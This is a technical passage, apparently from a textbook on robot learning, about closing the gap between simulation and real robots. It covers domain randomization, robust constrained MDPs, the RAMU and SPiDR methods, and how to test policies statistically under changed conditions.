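The schedule for redrawing parameters affects how a policy learns to use its memory. If friction changed independently at every step, past slips would not help the policy predict friction at the next step. If friction stayed fixed throughout each episode, the policy could learn to estimate it once and never update the estimate. Kumar and colleagues redrew the parameters with a probability of 0.4% at each step, or about once every 2.5 seconds.

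Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), separates identifying the conditions from walking. It trains in two stages:

1. An encoder network compresses 17 numbers about the simulator, including payload, friction and motor strength, into a list of eight numbers, $z$. A walking policy receives $z$ along with the robot's state, and both networks learn together by PPO.
2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate $z$ from the last half second of states and commands. The simulator supplies the correct answer, so the module simply learns to reduce its error $\|\hat z-z\|^2$.

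During the second stage, the robot walks using the module's own estimates, so the module also learns from the stumbles its mistakes cause. On the physical robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the walking policy sends 100 commands a second.

Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with other policies in simulation, using slightly wider parameter ranges and more frequent parameter changes than in training. They did not include a policy trained without randomization.

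| Policy | Success rate | Ground impact (lower is gentler) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization without adaptation | 62.4% | 4.20 |
| Adaptation by estimating the 17 numbers directly | 56.5% | 4.03 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 4.27 |
| Policy given the true $z$ | 76.2% | 3.90 |

RMA captured most of the benefit of knowing the true conditions. Estimating the 17 numbers directly worked less well, partly because different combinations of them can affect the robot's movement in the same way, whereas an estimate of $z$ only has to lead to the right command. However, the robot's feet hit the ground slightly harder with adaptation than without it.

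With RMA, the physical quadruped carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, equal to its own weight and twice the heaviest load in training. With the adaptation module switched off and more than 8 kilograms on its back, the robot rarely fell but did not move forward. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of adaptation, because the walking policy had learned to rely on $z$. The team did not test the policy trained without $z$ on hardware, to avoid damaging the robot.

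### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing dozens of ranges by hand takes repeated tests on the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a follow-up to the OpenAI hand study, replaces this work with automatic domain randomization (ADR). Each range starts as a single value from calibration, and the program then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parameter at random and set it to the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw the others from their ranges as usual.
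2. Run the policy and record how many goals it achieves.
3. When enough results have accumulated for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outwards. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

Training therefore starts with an easy problem and gets harder only as the policy improves. The network has limited capacity, so the designers expected that it could not memorise a separate solution for each of a very large number of simulators and would have to learn to adapt.

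The ranges ADR reaches reflect how much variation the policy can handle, which may be more or less than the real robot will encounter. The range for floor friction, for example, stops growing when the policy starts to fail at its edge, even if real floors are more slippery. Each test also fixes only one parameter at an extreme, so a policy can pass with a heavy object and with slippery fingers but fail when both occur together.

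The same study also tested randomized images. A network that estimated the cube's orientation had an average error of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones when it was trained without varied lighting, textures and camera positions. Training with this variation changed the errors to 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. Better calibration of the simulated hand also improved performance significantly, so randomization did not remove the need for an accurate starting model.

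*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) also addresses how to set the distribution of simulator parameters. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. For independent uniform ranges, it is the sum of the logarithms of their widths, so doubling the width of any range increases the entropy by the same amount.

### Fitting the ranges to the robot

Another approach, used in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), uses data from the physical robot. The engineer runs a policy on the robot, finds simulator settings that reproduce the recorded motion, centres the distribution on those settings and trains again.

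Recorded motion is more useful than a count of falls for identifying which floor the robot is on. Suppose the robot falls twice in 20 episodes with the fast gait. The probability of that result is 15% on the dry floor and 23% on the slippery one. An engineer who initially thought both floors equally likely would then give the slippery floor a probability of only 61%, and the two falls may have damaged the robot. A few seconds of data on how far the feet slid could be enough to identify the floor.

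Kumar and colleagues object that a legged robot may fall too often on difficult ground to collect three to five minutes of walking data there. RMA avoids this problem by learning in simulation how to adapt.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics and motor behaviour first, then randomizing only the remaining uncertainty while preserving the links between parameters. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) gives an example of such a link. A surface's static friction, which resists the start of sliding, must be at least as high as its dynamic friction, which acts during sliding. The standard software draws the two values independently and, if the dynamic value is higher, lowers it to match the static one. If both have the same range, this makes the two values equal on half of all simulated surfaces.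 The bicycle team instead drew the dynamic value first, then drew the static value from the part of the static range above it.

### How large the remaining gap can be

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves limits on how much less real-world return a policy from domain randomization can earn than the best possible policy for the real robot. The paper calls this difference the gap.

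Their proof assumes $M$ equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real robot exactly. Suppose some policy loses at most $C$ in every simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator. The policy from domain randomization has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses across all the simulators add up to at most $M\times C$. Since no loss can be negative, its loss on the real robot is also at most $M\times C$.

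The two gaits show how a loss can be concentrated in this way. The fast gait loses nothing on the dry floor but 4 points on the slippery one, where it scores 2.5 instead of 6.5. If 10% of floors are slippery, its average loss is only 0.4 points.

To find $C$, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that learns about its simulator as it acts. For an episode of $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the result is

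$$\text{Gap}=O\Big(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\Big)$$

Here $D$ bounds the expected number of steps from any state to any other by the quickest route, and $O$ omits a constant factor. Quadrupling the episode length $H$ roughly doubles the total gap, so the gap per step roughly halves. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the total gap grows even more slowly, as a power of the logarithm of $H$.

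These bounds matter only for long episodes. With two simulators, $D=50$ and a constant of 1, the general bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 260,000 steps, or nearly an hour and a half at 50 commands a second.

The theorem also requires a policy with memory and assumes that training finds the best one. For safety, its least realistic assumption is that the robot can get from any state to any other. A robot that breaks a leg or cannot stand up after a fall violates this assumption. Chen and colleagues prove that without it, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, so the gap per step may not shrink as episodes get longer. For example, the policy may learn which floor it is on by falling, and then be unable to get up and use that knowledge.

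When parameters vary continuously, the chance of drawing the real robot's exact values is zero, so the proof requires returns to change smoothly near those values. The bound's main term is then inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real robot. If ten parameters vary independently and uniformly, doubling every range divides that probability by 1,024 and multiplies the main term by the same factor. A policy's actual performance loss may be far smaller than the bound.

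### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

Recent work on walking robots also finds that widening the randomization ranges does not always help. Bao and colleagues warn that narrow ranges can exclude the real robot's parameters, while very broad ones can make a policy overcautious or unstable. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compares how closely a humanoid follows its commanded forward speed under three range widths.

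| Ranges | Typical speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.345 |
| Reference | 0.201 |
| Wide | 0.265 |

The wide ranges increased the error by about a third, which the study attributes to conservative behaviour, and the narrow ranges increased it even more. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. The study calls its reference ranges an optimal balance, but testing three settings is not enough to find an optimum. It also judged the ranges by tracking accuracy, so the best ranges for preventing falls might be different.

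Domain randomization does not always make policies more cautious. For the bicycle robot, policies trained with and without randomization performed about equally well in simulation, and those trained without it were slightly slower. Randomizing the motor gains brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle, though the team describes this as an informal observation.

Badly chosen ranges can also make a policy dangerous, as happened in the *DrEureka* tests when GPT-4 had little or no guidance on the ranges.

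### Effects missing from every simulator

Domain randomization can vary only effects that the simulator includes, however wide the ranges. On the real OpenAI hand, the block sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have. The real hand also managed only a few turns with a ball. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect this was because they had not varied any of the simulator's rolling settings.

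Motors caused similar trouble for the quadruped in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*. Training varied its foot friction, bounce, body mass, and starting positions and speeds, and included random pushes, but none of the varied quantities could reproduce a motor that responds late. The policy had significant problems on the real robot until the team added a learned model of the motors.

The arm experiment is the most direct evidence that delay matters, since keeping the time between commands constant lowered the success rate from 89% to 29%. Current projects often randomize delay. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) delays a legged robot's terrain measurements by up to 60 milliseconds. *DexHOT* (2026) delays a robot hand's observations and commands by up to two control steps each, or 67 milliseconds. Neither range includes delays as long as 200 milliseconds.

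Engineers can add random disturbances to represent effects they have not identified. The first OpenAI hand study applied small random forces to the block, and the Rubik's cube study generated disturbances with randomly initialised networks instead of a trained adversary. These disturbances can make a policy less dependent on precise predictions, but random forces do not reproduce the effect of a delayed command.

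Some omissions from the simulator become apparent only on the robot. When *HuMBLE* (2026) first ran its policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid, the ankles were too stiff. It then added rough terrain to the simulator, which exposed the policy to a wider range of ankle angles and impacts. For another humanoid, Atlas R1, it randomized joint friction because the ankle mechanism tended to stick.

A policy can also meet its safety limit on average across the simulators but violate it on the real robot. This happened in As and colleagues' experiments with a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped.

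## Constraints that account for model error

In the two-gait example, a robot that just meets a budget of 0.02 on the dry floor falls in 7% of episodes on the slippery one.

The obvious remedy is to train on both floors equally often and apply the budget to the average. If $q$ is the share of episodes with the fast gait, the average fall rate is

$$\tfrac12(0.005+0.035\,q)+\tfrac12(0.01+0.14\,q)=0.0075+0.0875\,q$$

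This reaches 0.02 at $q=1/7$. The robot still falls in 3% of episodes on the slippery floor, but its low fall rate on the dry floor brings the average down to 2%. To stay within 2% on each floor separately, it can use the fast gait in only 1/14 of episodes.

| Where the 2% budget applies | Share of fast episodes | Falls on the dry floor | Falls on the slippery floor | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
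| Dry floor only | 3/7 | 2% | 7% | 8.29 |
| Average of both floors | 1/7 | 1% | 3% | 7.43 |
| Each floor | 1/14 | 0.75% | 2% | 7.21 |

### A budget for every possible model

The strictest of these requirements is an example of a robust constrained Markov decision process (robust CMDP). It combines the worst-case objective with a worst-case budget:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} J(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} C(\pi,P)\le d$$

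Russel, Benosman and Van Baar proposed this combination and a Lagrangian method for solving it in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020). Newer work, such as *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), still uses a minimax formulation.

Russel and colleagues' uncertainty set contains all transition probabilities close to those estimated from data. For each state and action, the absolute differences from the estimates may add up to at most $\psi$. A follow-up, *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021), calculates this limit from the number of recorded transitions $n$:

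$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S\,A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the set does not contain the true probabilities. With ten states, four actions, $\delta=0.05$ and 100 observed transitions from each state-action pair, $\psi$ is about 0.52. An adversary can then shift up to 26 percentage points of probability from good next states to bad ones. Reducing this limit to 2.6 points requires 100 times as much data.

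According to *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the program finds the worst case by sorting the next states by value or by cost and reassigning as much probability as the limit allows. This requires a finite list of states, which a walking robot does not have. Russel and colleagues left continuous problems and robot tests to future work.

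Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) tested the algorithm from *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* on several simulated tasks from the Real-World RL suite. This benchmark adds safety constraints and changes in physics to standard control problems.

### Different worst cases for reward and cost

In a robust CMDP, the return and the safety constraint can have different worst-case models. For a walking robot, a heavy load may reduce the return the most because it slows the robot down, while a slippery floor causes the most falls. The policy is then evaluated using its return with the heavy load and its falls on the slippery floor, even if no single model in the set has both.

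The return and the cost then come from different dynamics, so the Lagrangian method can no longer merge reward and cost into the single reward $r-\lambda c$. The usual proof that the duality gap is zero also fails.

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, prove that training can also get stuck. Their example has two possible models and two actions. If the policy always takes the second action, a small shift towards the first improves the main objective under one model but raises the constraint cost under the other. The two effects cancel, so gradient-based training stops, although always taking the first action would be better. For $\gamma=0.99$, they prove that in some problems a policy where training gets stuck this way is at least 18.6 worse on the Lagrangian than the best policy,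 when no single discounted cost can exceed 100.

Their alternative never adds the two gradients together. In terms of return, it works as follows:

1. Set a target for the worst-case return.
2. Train a policy to reduce its largest shortfall, which may be a return below the target or a cost over budget. Each update works only on whichever shortfall is currently largest.
3. If the policy ends with no shortfall, raise the target. Otherwise lower it, and repeat with a narrower range of possible targets.

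For the two gaits, this search would converge to a return of 7.21. Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that their algorithm was the first guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP, but they have since added an erratum stating that the proof contains an error and the main result is incorrect. Even with an sa-rectangular uncertainty set, where the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* proves that just deciding whether any policy meets the budgets is also NP-hard.

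The method still performed better in experiments on small problems. Kitamura and colleagues generated random environments with five constraints each and averaged the results over ten runs. Their algorithm quickly found policies that met the constraints at low cost, while the Lagrangian method failed to do so in some settings.

*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) finds that the best action in a robust CMDP can depend on what happened earlier in the episode, unlike in problems with only a worst-case objective or only a budget.

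*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* takes a simpler approach, in which the adversary learns dynamics that minimise a single objective, the Lagrangian, which combines reward and cost. The dynamics that most reduce this combined score may not be the ones that cause the most falls, so the method can underestimate the worst-case cost.

### Giving more weight to bad models

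Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search for a worst model. Their method, RAMU, starts from a probability distribution $\mu$ over models and applies a risk measure $\rho$ to the differences between them. The cost critic learns to satisfy

$$Q_c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho_{p\sim\mu}\Big(\mathbb E_{s'\sim p,\,a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

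RAMU still averages over random outcomes within each model. The risk measure it applies across models could be CVaR, but Queeney and Benosman mainly used the Wang transform, which counts every model and gives worse ones more weight. With five sampled models and their setting, the weights are 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from the model with the highest predicted cost to the one with the lowest. If the models predict future costs of 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2, the plain average is 5 and RAMU's estimate is about 7.

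A separate reward critic gives the most weight to the models with the lowest future reward. Each critic ranks the models separately, so the worst models for reward can differ from the worst models for cost. Queeney and Benosman prove that the resulting problem is equivalent to one in which an opponent reweights $\mu$ at every state and action, within limits that depend on the risk measure. The proof does not guarantee that a neural network will solve either problem. RAMU lacks formal safety guarantees, according to As and colleagues.

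RAMU needs data from only one training environment. It creates the other models by altering recorded movements:

$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+x)$$

In the experiments, $x$ varied between −0.2 and 0.2 for each part of the state, so a joint that turned 10 degrees in the recording could turn anywhere from 8 to 12 degrees in the altered versions. The method requires no knowledge of masses or friction, but it can only stretch or shrink movements that occurred. For example, it cannot add a sideways slide if the robot did not slide sideways in the recording.

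Queeney and Benosman tested the methods on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged walker and a quadruped each walk and run. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the budget allowed 100 of them to be unsafe. They trained each method five times per task and ran each policy for ten episodes in every changed test environment. Reward and cost in the table are relative to ordinary constrained learning.

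| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, plain average over models | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as in the tests | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that raises cost | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

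Most of RAMU's improvement came from the altered movements. Averaging over them raised the share of policies within budget from 51% to 74%, and weighting the bad models more heavily added another six percentage points. Training with an adversary was about as effective, but the adversary took over the robot's actions 5% of the time, which could be dangerous on a physical robot.

The performance of domain randomization depended heavily on which parameter it varied. It earned the highest reward when it varied the parameter that would change in the tests and trained on some of the test environments, but it was barely safer than ordinary constrained learning when it varied a different parameter. RAMU had no such information about the tests, but a fifth of its results still exceeded the safety budget.

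### Charging for disagreement between simulators

SPiDR keeps domain randomization and adds a charge to the cost wherever the simulators disagree. As and colleagues derive this charge from a bound on the cost of a policy on the real robot:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathbb E_{\xi}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_{\xi,\pi}}\big[D_W(P_\xi,P_{\text{real}})(s,a)\big]$$

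The first term is the average cost across the simulators. $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the simulator's predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. If both next states are certain, it is the distance between them. $L_C$ is the steepest rate at which the expected future cost changes with the state, and $d_{\xi,\pi}$ describes how often the policy visits each situation in simulator $\xi$.

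Small errors can add up to a large cost. Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the simulators mispredict the robot's position by an average of 1 millimetre per step, and each millimetre of error can raise the future cost by 0.1. The second term is then 9.9. The bound includes only errors in situations the policy visits, so a policy can lower the bound by staying where the simulators are accurate.

But $D_W$ compares the simulators with the real robot, and there are no real data during training. As and colleagues therefore measure how much the simulators differ from one another. They take $n$ simulators, start them all in the same state, apply the same action and record the next states $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The disagreement is the sum of the variances over all parts of the state:

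$$v(s,a)=\sum_j \text{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j})$$

Training then runs as follows:

1. Draw random parameters for many simulators, as in ordinary domain randomization. Draw another $n$ sets of parameters to accompany each one.
2. Let the policy choose an action in each main simulator, and record the next state, reward $r$ and cost $c$.
3. Repeat the same step in the $n$ accompanying simulators and calculate $v$.
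4. Replace the recorded cost with $c+\lambda v$.
5. Train the policy on these data with any method for constrained learning, keeping the original budget.

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight that the engineer chooses, not a Lagrange multiplier. The simulators run in parallel, so training with up to 32 accompanying simulators took only slightly longer than training with ordinary domain randomization. Eight were enough to satisfy the safety constraint in all three tasks that As and colleagues used for this test.

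The two gaits give a simplified version. Let $v$ be the variance of a gait's fall probability across the two floors. The fast gait's probabilities of 0.04 and 0.15 have a variance of 0.003025, while the slow gait's 0.005 and 0.01 have a variance of only 0.00000625. With $\lambda=28.2$, the penalised costs are

$$\text{fast: } 0.095+28.2\times0.003025\approx0.180\qquad \text{slow: } 0.0075+28.2\times0.00000625\approx0.0077$$

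The budget of 0.02 now allows the fast gait in about 1/14 of episodes, a limit just strict enough to protect the robot on the slippery floor. Training still averages over both floors and never searches for the worst one. With a smaller $\lambda$, the robot would exceed 2% on the slippery floor. A larger $\lambda$ would make it use the fast gait less, and above 2,000 even the slow gait would be over budget.

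In a simulated cart and pole, disagreement was highest near the upright position, where a small error determines which way the pole falls, and it generally increased with the commanded force. In a simulated quadruped run, disagreement spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy within the penalised budget is also within the real budget, provided that the penalty is at least as large as the true model error requires. That condition is the difficult part, because $v$ contains no information from the real robot. They support it with a second result. With high probability,

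$$\max_\xi D_W(P_\xi,P_{\text{real}})\le C_1\,v+C_2\,\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}}+\frac{C_4}{n}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real robot and each simulator may differ from the average simulator. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not $C_2\varepsilon$, which As and colleagues call irreducible model mismatch.

The penalty $\lambda v$ has no separate term for this mismatch. The proof instead assumes that the sampled next states always differ by some minimum amount, so $v$ is never close to zero and a large enough $\lambda$ can cover the other terms as well. But the required $\lambda$ depends on $\varepsilon$, which an engineer cannot measure in simulation. The measure of difference behind $\varepsilon$ is also infinite if the real robot can do something that never happens in any simulator.

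An error that all the simulators share is therefore the most serious weakness. Suppose neither simulated floor includes a motor delay that raises the fast gait's real fall rate on the slippery floor from 15% to 30%. The simulators' predictions differ as much as before, so the robot still uses the fast gait in 1/14 of episodes. It now falls in about 3.1% of episodes on the slippery floor. Meeting the 2% limit would require $\lambda$ to be about three times as large, but the simulator results would not show this.

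As and colleagues argue against ordinary domain randomization by constructing a case in which every simulator has the same error. For example, one action leads to a permanently costly state with probability 55% in every simulator, and another does so with probability 50%. The budget allows a probability of up to 55%, so training picks the first action, which earns more reward. In reality, the probabilities are 60% and 55%, so only the second action is safe. Changing the mix of simulators cannot help because they are all identical.

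SPiDR's penalty doesn't help identify the unsafe action here either. The sampled next states differ only by chance, and their variance is slightly lower for the unsafe action (0.2475) than for the safe one (0.25).

### Choosing the penalty weight

The weight $\lambda$ has no direct interpretation because the size of the disagreement $v$ depends on the robot and the units. $v$ sums squared differences in position, angle and speed. A weight of 0.6 worked for balancing a simulated pole on a cart, while a physical race car needed about 45.

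As and colleagues recommend estimating the typical size of $v$ in simulation and choosing a range of weights that make $\lambda v$ about as large as the cost. The engineer then tests the largest weight on the real robot and lowers it step by step until the real cost is close to the budget. If the first weight is large enough, the first run is safe and the later runs only recover lost performance, but the engineer can't know this without knowing roughly how inaccurate the simulator is. Lowering the weight also reduces the safety margin, so a later change in the floor or the motors could put the robot over budget.

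With this procedure, the engineer searches over one number instead of tuning many reward terms by trial and error, but must finish the search on hardware. The guarantee requires real data unless the engineer already has a suitable $\lambda$.

### SPiDR in changed simulators

As and colleagues first tested SPiDR in six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Four came from the Real-World RL suite: swinging up a pole, and moving a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. The other two were a Safety Gym navigation task and a race car task. In each task, the test simulator differed from the training simulators in ways that training had not covered. For the quadruped, training varied some of the motor settings, and the tests also changed the torso's density and the floor friction. For the race car, the training simulators left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which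 the test simulator included.

SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks, while policies trained in a single simulator or with ordinary domain randomization exceeded it. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the tasks from the Real-World RL suite. On the race car, where the simulators all omitted the same effect, only SPiDR stayed within the limit. Disagreement between the simplified simulators was evidently a good enough indicator of model error in this case, although the theory does not guarantee that it will be.

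When As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the car trained with ordinary domain randomization still exceeded the limit. They also compared the penalty with the actual increase in cost between the training and test simulators. The penalty was larger in every task, but the margin was close to zero for the humanoid.

SPiDR also worked in a version of the pole task where the policy saw only greyscale images. The penalty used the exact simulated state, which the policy never received. Training took about 33 minutes with the penalty, compared with 30 without it.

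### SPiDR on two physical robots

The physical race car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena. Hitting an obstacle added a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes added a higher cost. The Unitree Go1 quadruped had to follow commands to walk and turn, and incurred a cost of 1 at each time step when any joint came too close to the end of its range. As and colleagues chose this limit because excessive joint motion can make the legs collide, causing falls or damage. They ran five trials per policy on the car and ten on the quadruped, where every policy received the same command sequences.

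SPiDR kept the average cost within the limit on both robots. Ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. As and colleagues got the same result on the quadruped when they replaced SAC with PPO.

SPiDR's added caution did not noticeably reduce performance. On the quadruped, SPiDR and domain randomization lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. On the car, SPiDR achieved a higher reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target.

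These trials are direct evidence that SPiDR's penalty can keep a robot within its limit when ordinary randomization does not. They are weaker evidence that SPiDR works without real data, because As and colleagues used the same robots to refine $\lambda$. Each car policy also had only five trials, and a policy that crashes in one run out of 20 would complete five runs without a crash about 77% of the time.

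On the quadruped, RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. However, As and colleagues trained RAMU with its default settings in a single simulator, whereas SPiDR used domain randomization. They suggest that RAMU might also transfer better with randomization, but did not test this.

A simpler alternative to SPiDR is to train with a smaller budget. In the two-gait example, lowering the average budget from 0.02 to 0.01375 would also limit the fast gait to 1/14 of episodes. As and colleagues tried this on the physical car with training budgets of 7.5 and 0. The smaller budgets reduced the real cost, but the car still exceeded its limit. With a budget of 0, training failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A smaller budget also applies the same margin everywhere, while SPiDR adds the largest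 penalty in situations where the simulators disagree.

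## Simulation tests under changed conditions

Before anyone runs a policy on a robot, a perturbation sweep can show how it copes with model error. A sweep has four steps:

1. Train a policy and freeze it, so that it can no longer learn.
2. Choose one condition, such as floor friction, and a series of values around its nominal setting.
3. Run the policy for a fixed number of episodes at each value, leaving everything else unchanged.
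4. Record the return and the cost at each value, then repeat with another condition.

*RobustRLlib* (2026), by Chen, Hu and colleagues, tests a simulated one-legged hopper at 60% to 140% of normal gravity, in steps of ten percentage points.

The timing of a change matters as well as its size. RobustRLlib includes sensor noise that changes at every step and offsets that last a whole episode. It also includes motors that weaken steadily from 100% to 80% of their strength over 1,000 steps, and shoves of 60 newtons at regular intervals.

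### What the tests measure

The two gaits show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose an engineer tests them on five floors that range from dry to slippery in equal steps, and each gait's fall rate rises linearly from the driest floor to the most slippery. The engineer accepts falls in up to 10% of episodes.

| Measure | Fast gait | Slow gait |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10 | 7 |
| Drop in return from the dry floor to the slippery one | 0 | 0 |
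| Falls, average of the five floors | 9.5% | 0.75% |
| Falls on the worst floor | 15% | 1% |
| Floors within the 10% limit | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fast gait has the higher return, which does not drop on any floor. Its average fall rate is also within the limit, because the safer floors offset the two on which it falls too often. The problem appears only in the last two rows. But the worst result depends on the range of floors tested. If the sweep had stopped at the middle floor, the fast gait's worst fall rate would have been 9.5%, and it would have passed every test.

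A small drop from nominal performance can also be misleading, because a policy that already performs badly cannot get much worse. A robot that stands still under nominal conditions will probably stand still on a slippery floor too, so its performance does not drop.

The average number of unsafe steps per episode and the share of episodes within budget can rank policies differently. Suppose the budget is 20 unsafe steps per episode. One policy has no unsafe steps in 90% of episodes and 300 in the other 10%, so it averages 30. Another has 21 in every episode. The second policy has the lower average, but it exceeds the budget in every episode, whereas the first exceeds it in only 10%. An engineer needs both measures, and preferably the full distribution of unsafe steps per episode.

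Testing a frozen policy across a range of simulated conditions does not count the safety violations that happened during training. If the robot learns on its own hardware, an engineer has to count those separately.

To compare different tasks, benchmarks usually rescale the return:

$$S=100\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

For RobustRLlib's hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20, the return of a policy that acts at random, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234, the return of an expert policy. A return of 1,607 is halfway between the two, so it scores 50. The score has all the weaknesses of the return. For example, it doesn't account for hard landings if the reward leaves them out.

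### When the training and test ranges coincide

Testing a policy under its training conditions measures how well it learned those conditions but gives little evidence of how it will perform under others. In Queeney and Benosman's experiments, for example, domain randomization made policies much safer only when training varied the parameter that the tests changed.

In RobustRLlib, the test conditions partly overlap with those used to train one of the methods. The benchmark groups its tests into four levels of increasing difficulty. For the three simulated walking and running robots, the mildest level sets gravity, the robot's build or the strength of its motors to 0.9 or 1.1 times the nominal value. DR-SAC, the benchmark's version of SAC with domain randomization, draws the same three quantities from the range 0.9 to 1.1 during training. The mildest tests are therefore at the edge of DR-SAC's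 training range, while ordinary SAC has trained only at 1.0. The three harder levels, which reach 0.6 and 1.4, are a better test of whether DR-SAC's robustness extends beyond its training.

The test range should also reflect conditions measured on the real robot. For a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, Chen and colleagues took the delay and command noise from hardware logs. They used the measured values, 83 milliseconds and 0.020 radians, as the second of four test levels, so the sweep covers both milder and harsher conditions than the robot's own. Without such measurements, a sweep can show where a policy fails, but not whether the robot will ever encounter those conditions.

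The size of a change poorly predicts the harm it does. In the same battery task, the strongest blur altered the camera image by 13% but reduced the policy's score to a third of its nominal value. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much and had almost no effect on the score. The policy had learned from human demonstrations, and the score measured how closely it followed a recorded demonstration, which only indirectly indicates whether it inserts the battery.

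### How many episodes and training runs are enough

A policy that never falls in a test may still fall in use. If its true fall rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the probability of $n$ episodes without a fall is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Episodes without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
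|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The fast gait falls in 4% of episodes on the dry floor, so it would complete 44% of 20-episode tests without a fall. Comparisons between policies are also uncertain with so few episodes. If two equally safe policies each ran 20 episodes and fell in three of the 40, all three falls would belong to the same policy 23% of the time.

Testing more conditions makes the worst result less reliable. Suppose a policy has a 4% chance of falling in each episode under all 50 conditions, and the engineer runs 20 episodes per condition. There is an 89% chance that at least one condition will have three or more falls, an apparent rate of at least 15%. The engineer might then spend weeks trying to fix a weakness that does not exist. Rerunning the apparent worst case with new episodes is a simple way to check whether the weakness is real.

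Training results also depend on chance. A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, including the network's starting parameters and the actions the policy tries during training. Two training runs with the same code but different seeds can produce one policy that walks and another that falls over. Testing one policy for more episodes gives a better estimate of that policy's performance, but not of how the method would perform if it were trained again.

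Suppose 20% of training runs produce a policy that always falls, and the rest produce policies that never fall. Testing five policies for 20 episodes each gives 100 episodes. If these were independent, the standard error of the fall rate would be 4 percentage points. But every episode with the same policy ends the same way, so there are only five independent observations, and the standard error is 18 points. Even if none of the five policies falls, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of bad training runs is 45%. With three policies, none of which falls, it is 63%.

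In most of its tests, RobustRLlib trains each method with five seeds and runs each resulting policy for 20 episodes per condition. It tests every policy on the same 20 sets of random draws, so no method gets easier episodes than another, but a method's 100 episodes per condition cover only those 20 sets.

### Comparing learned policies with model-based controllers

Robustness tests in robotics often compare one learning method with another. An early benchmark, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), put learned policies and conventional controllers in the same simulator. It has three simple systems: a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. An engineer can set limits on the state and the commands, vary masses and lengths, and add disturbances to the commands, the sensor readings or the robot's body.

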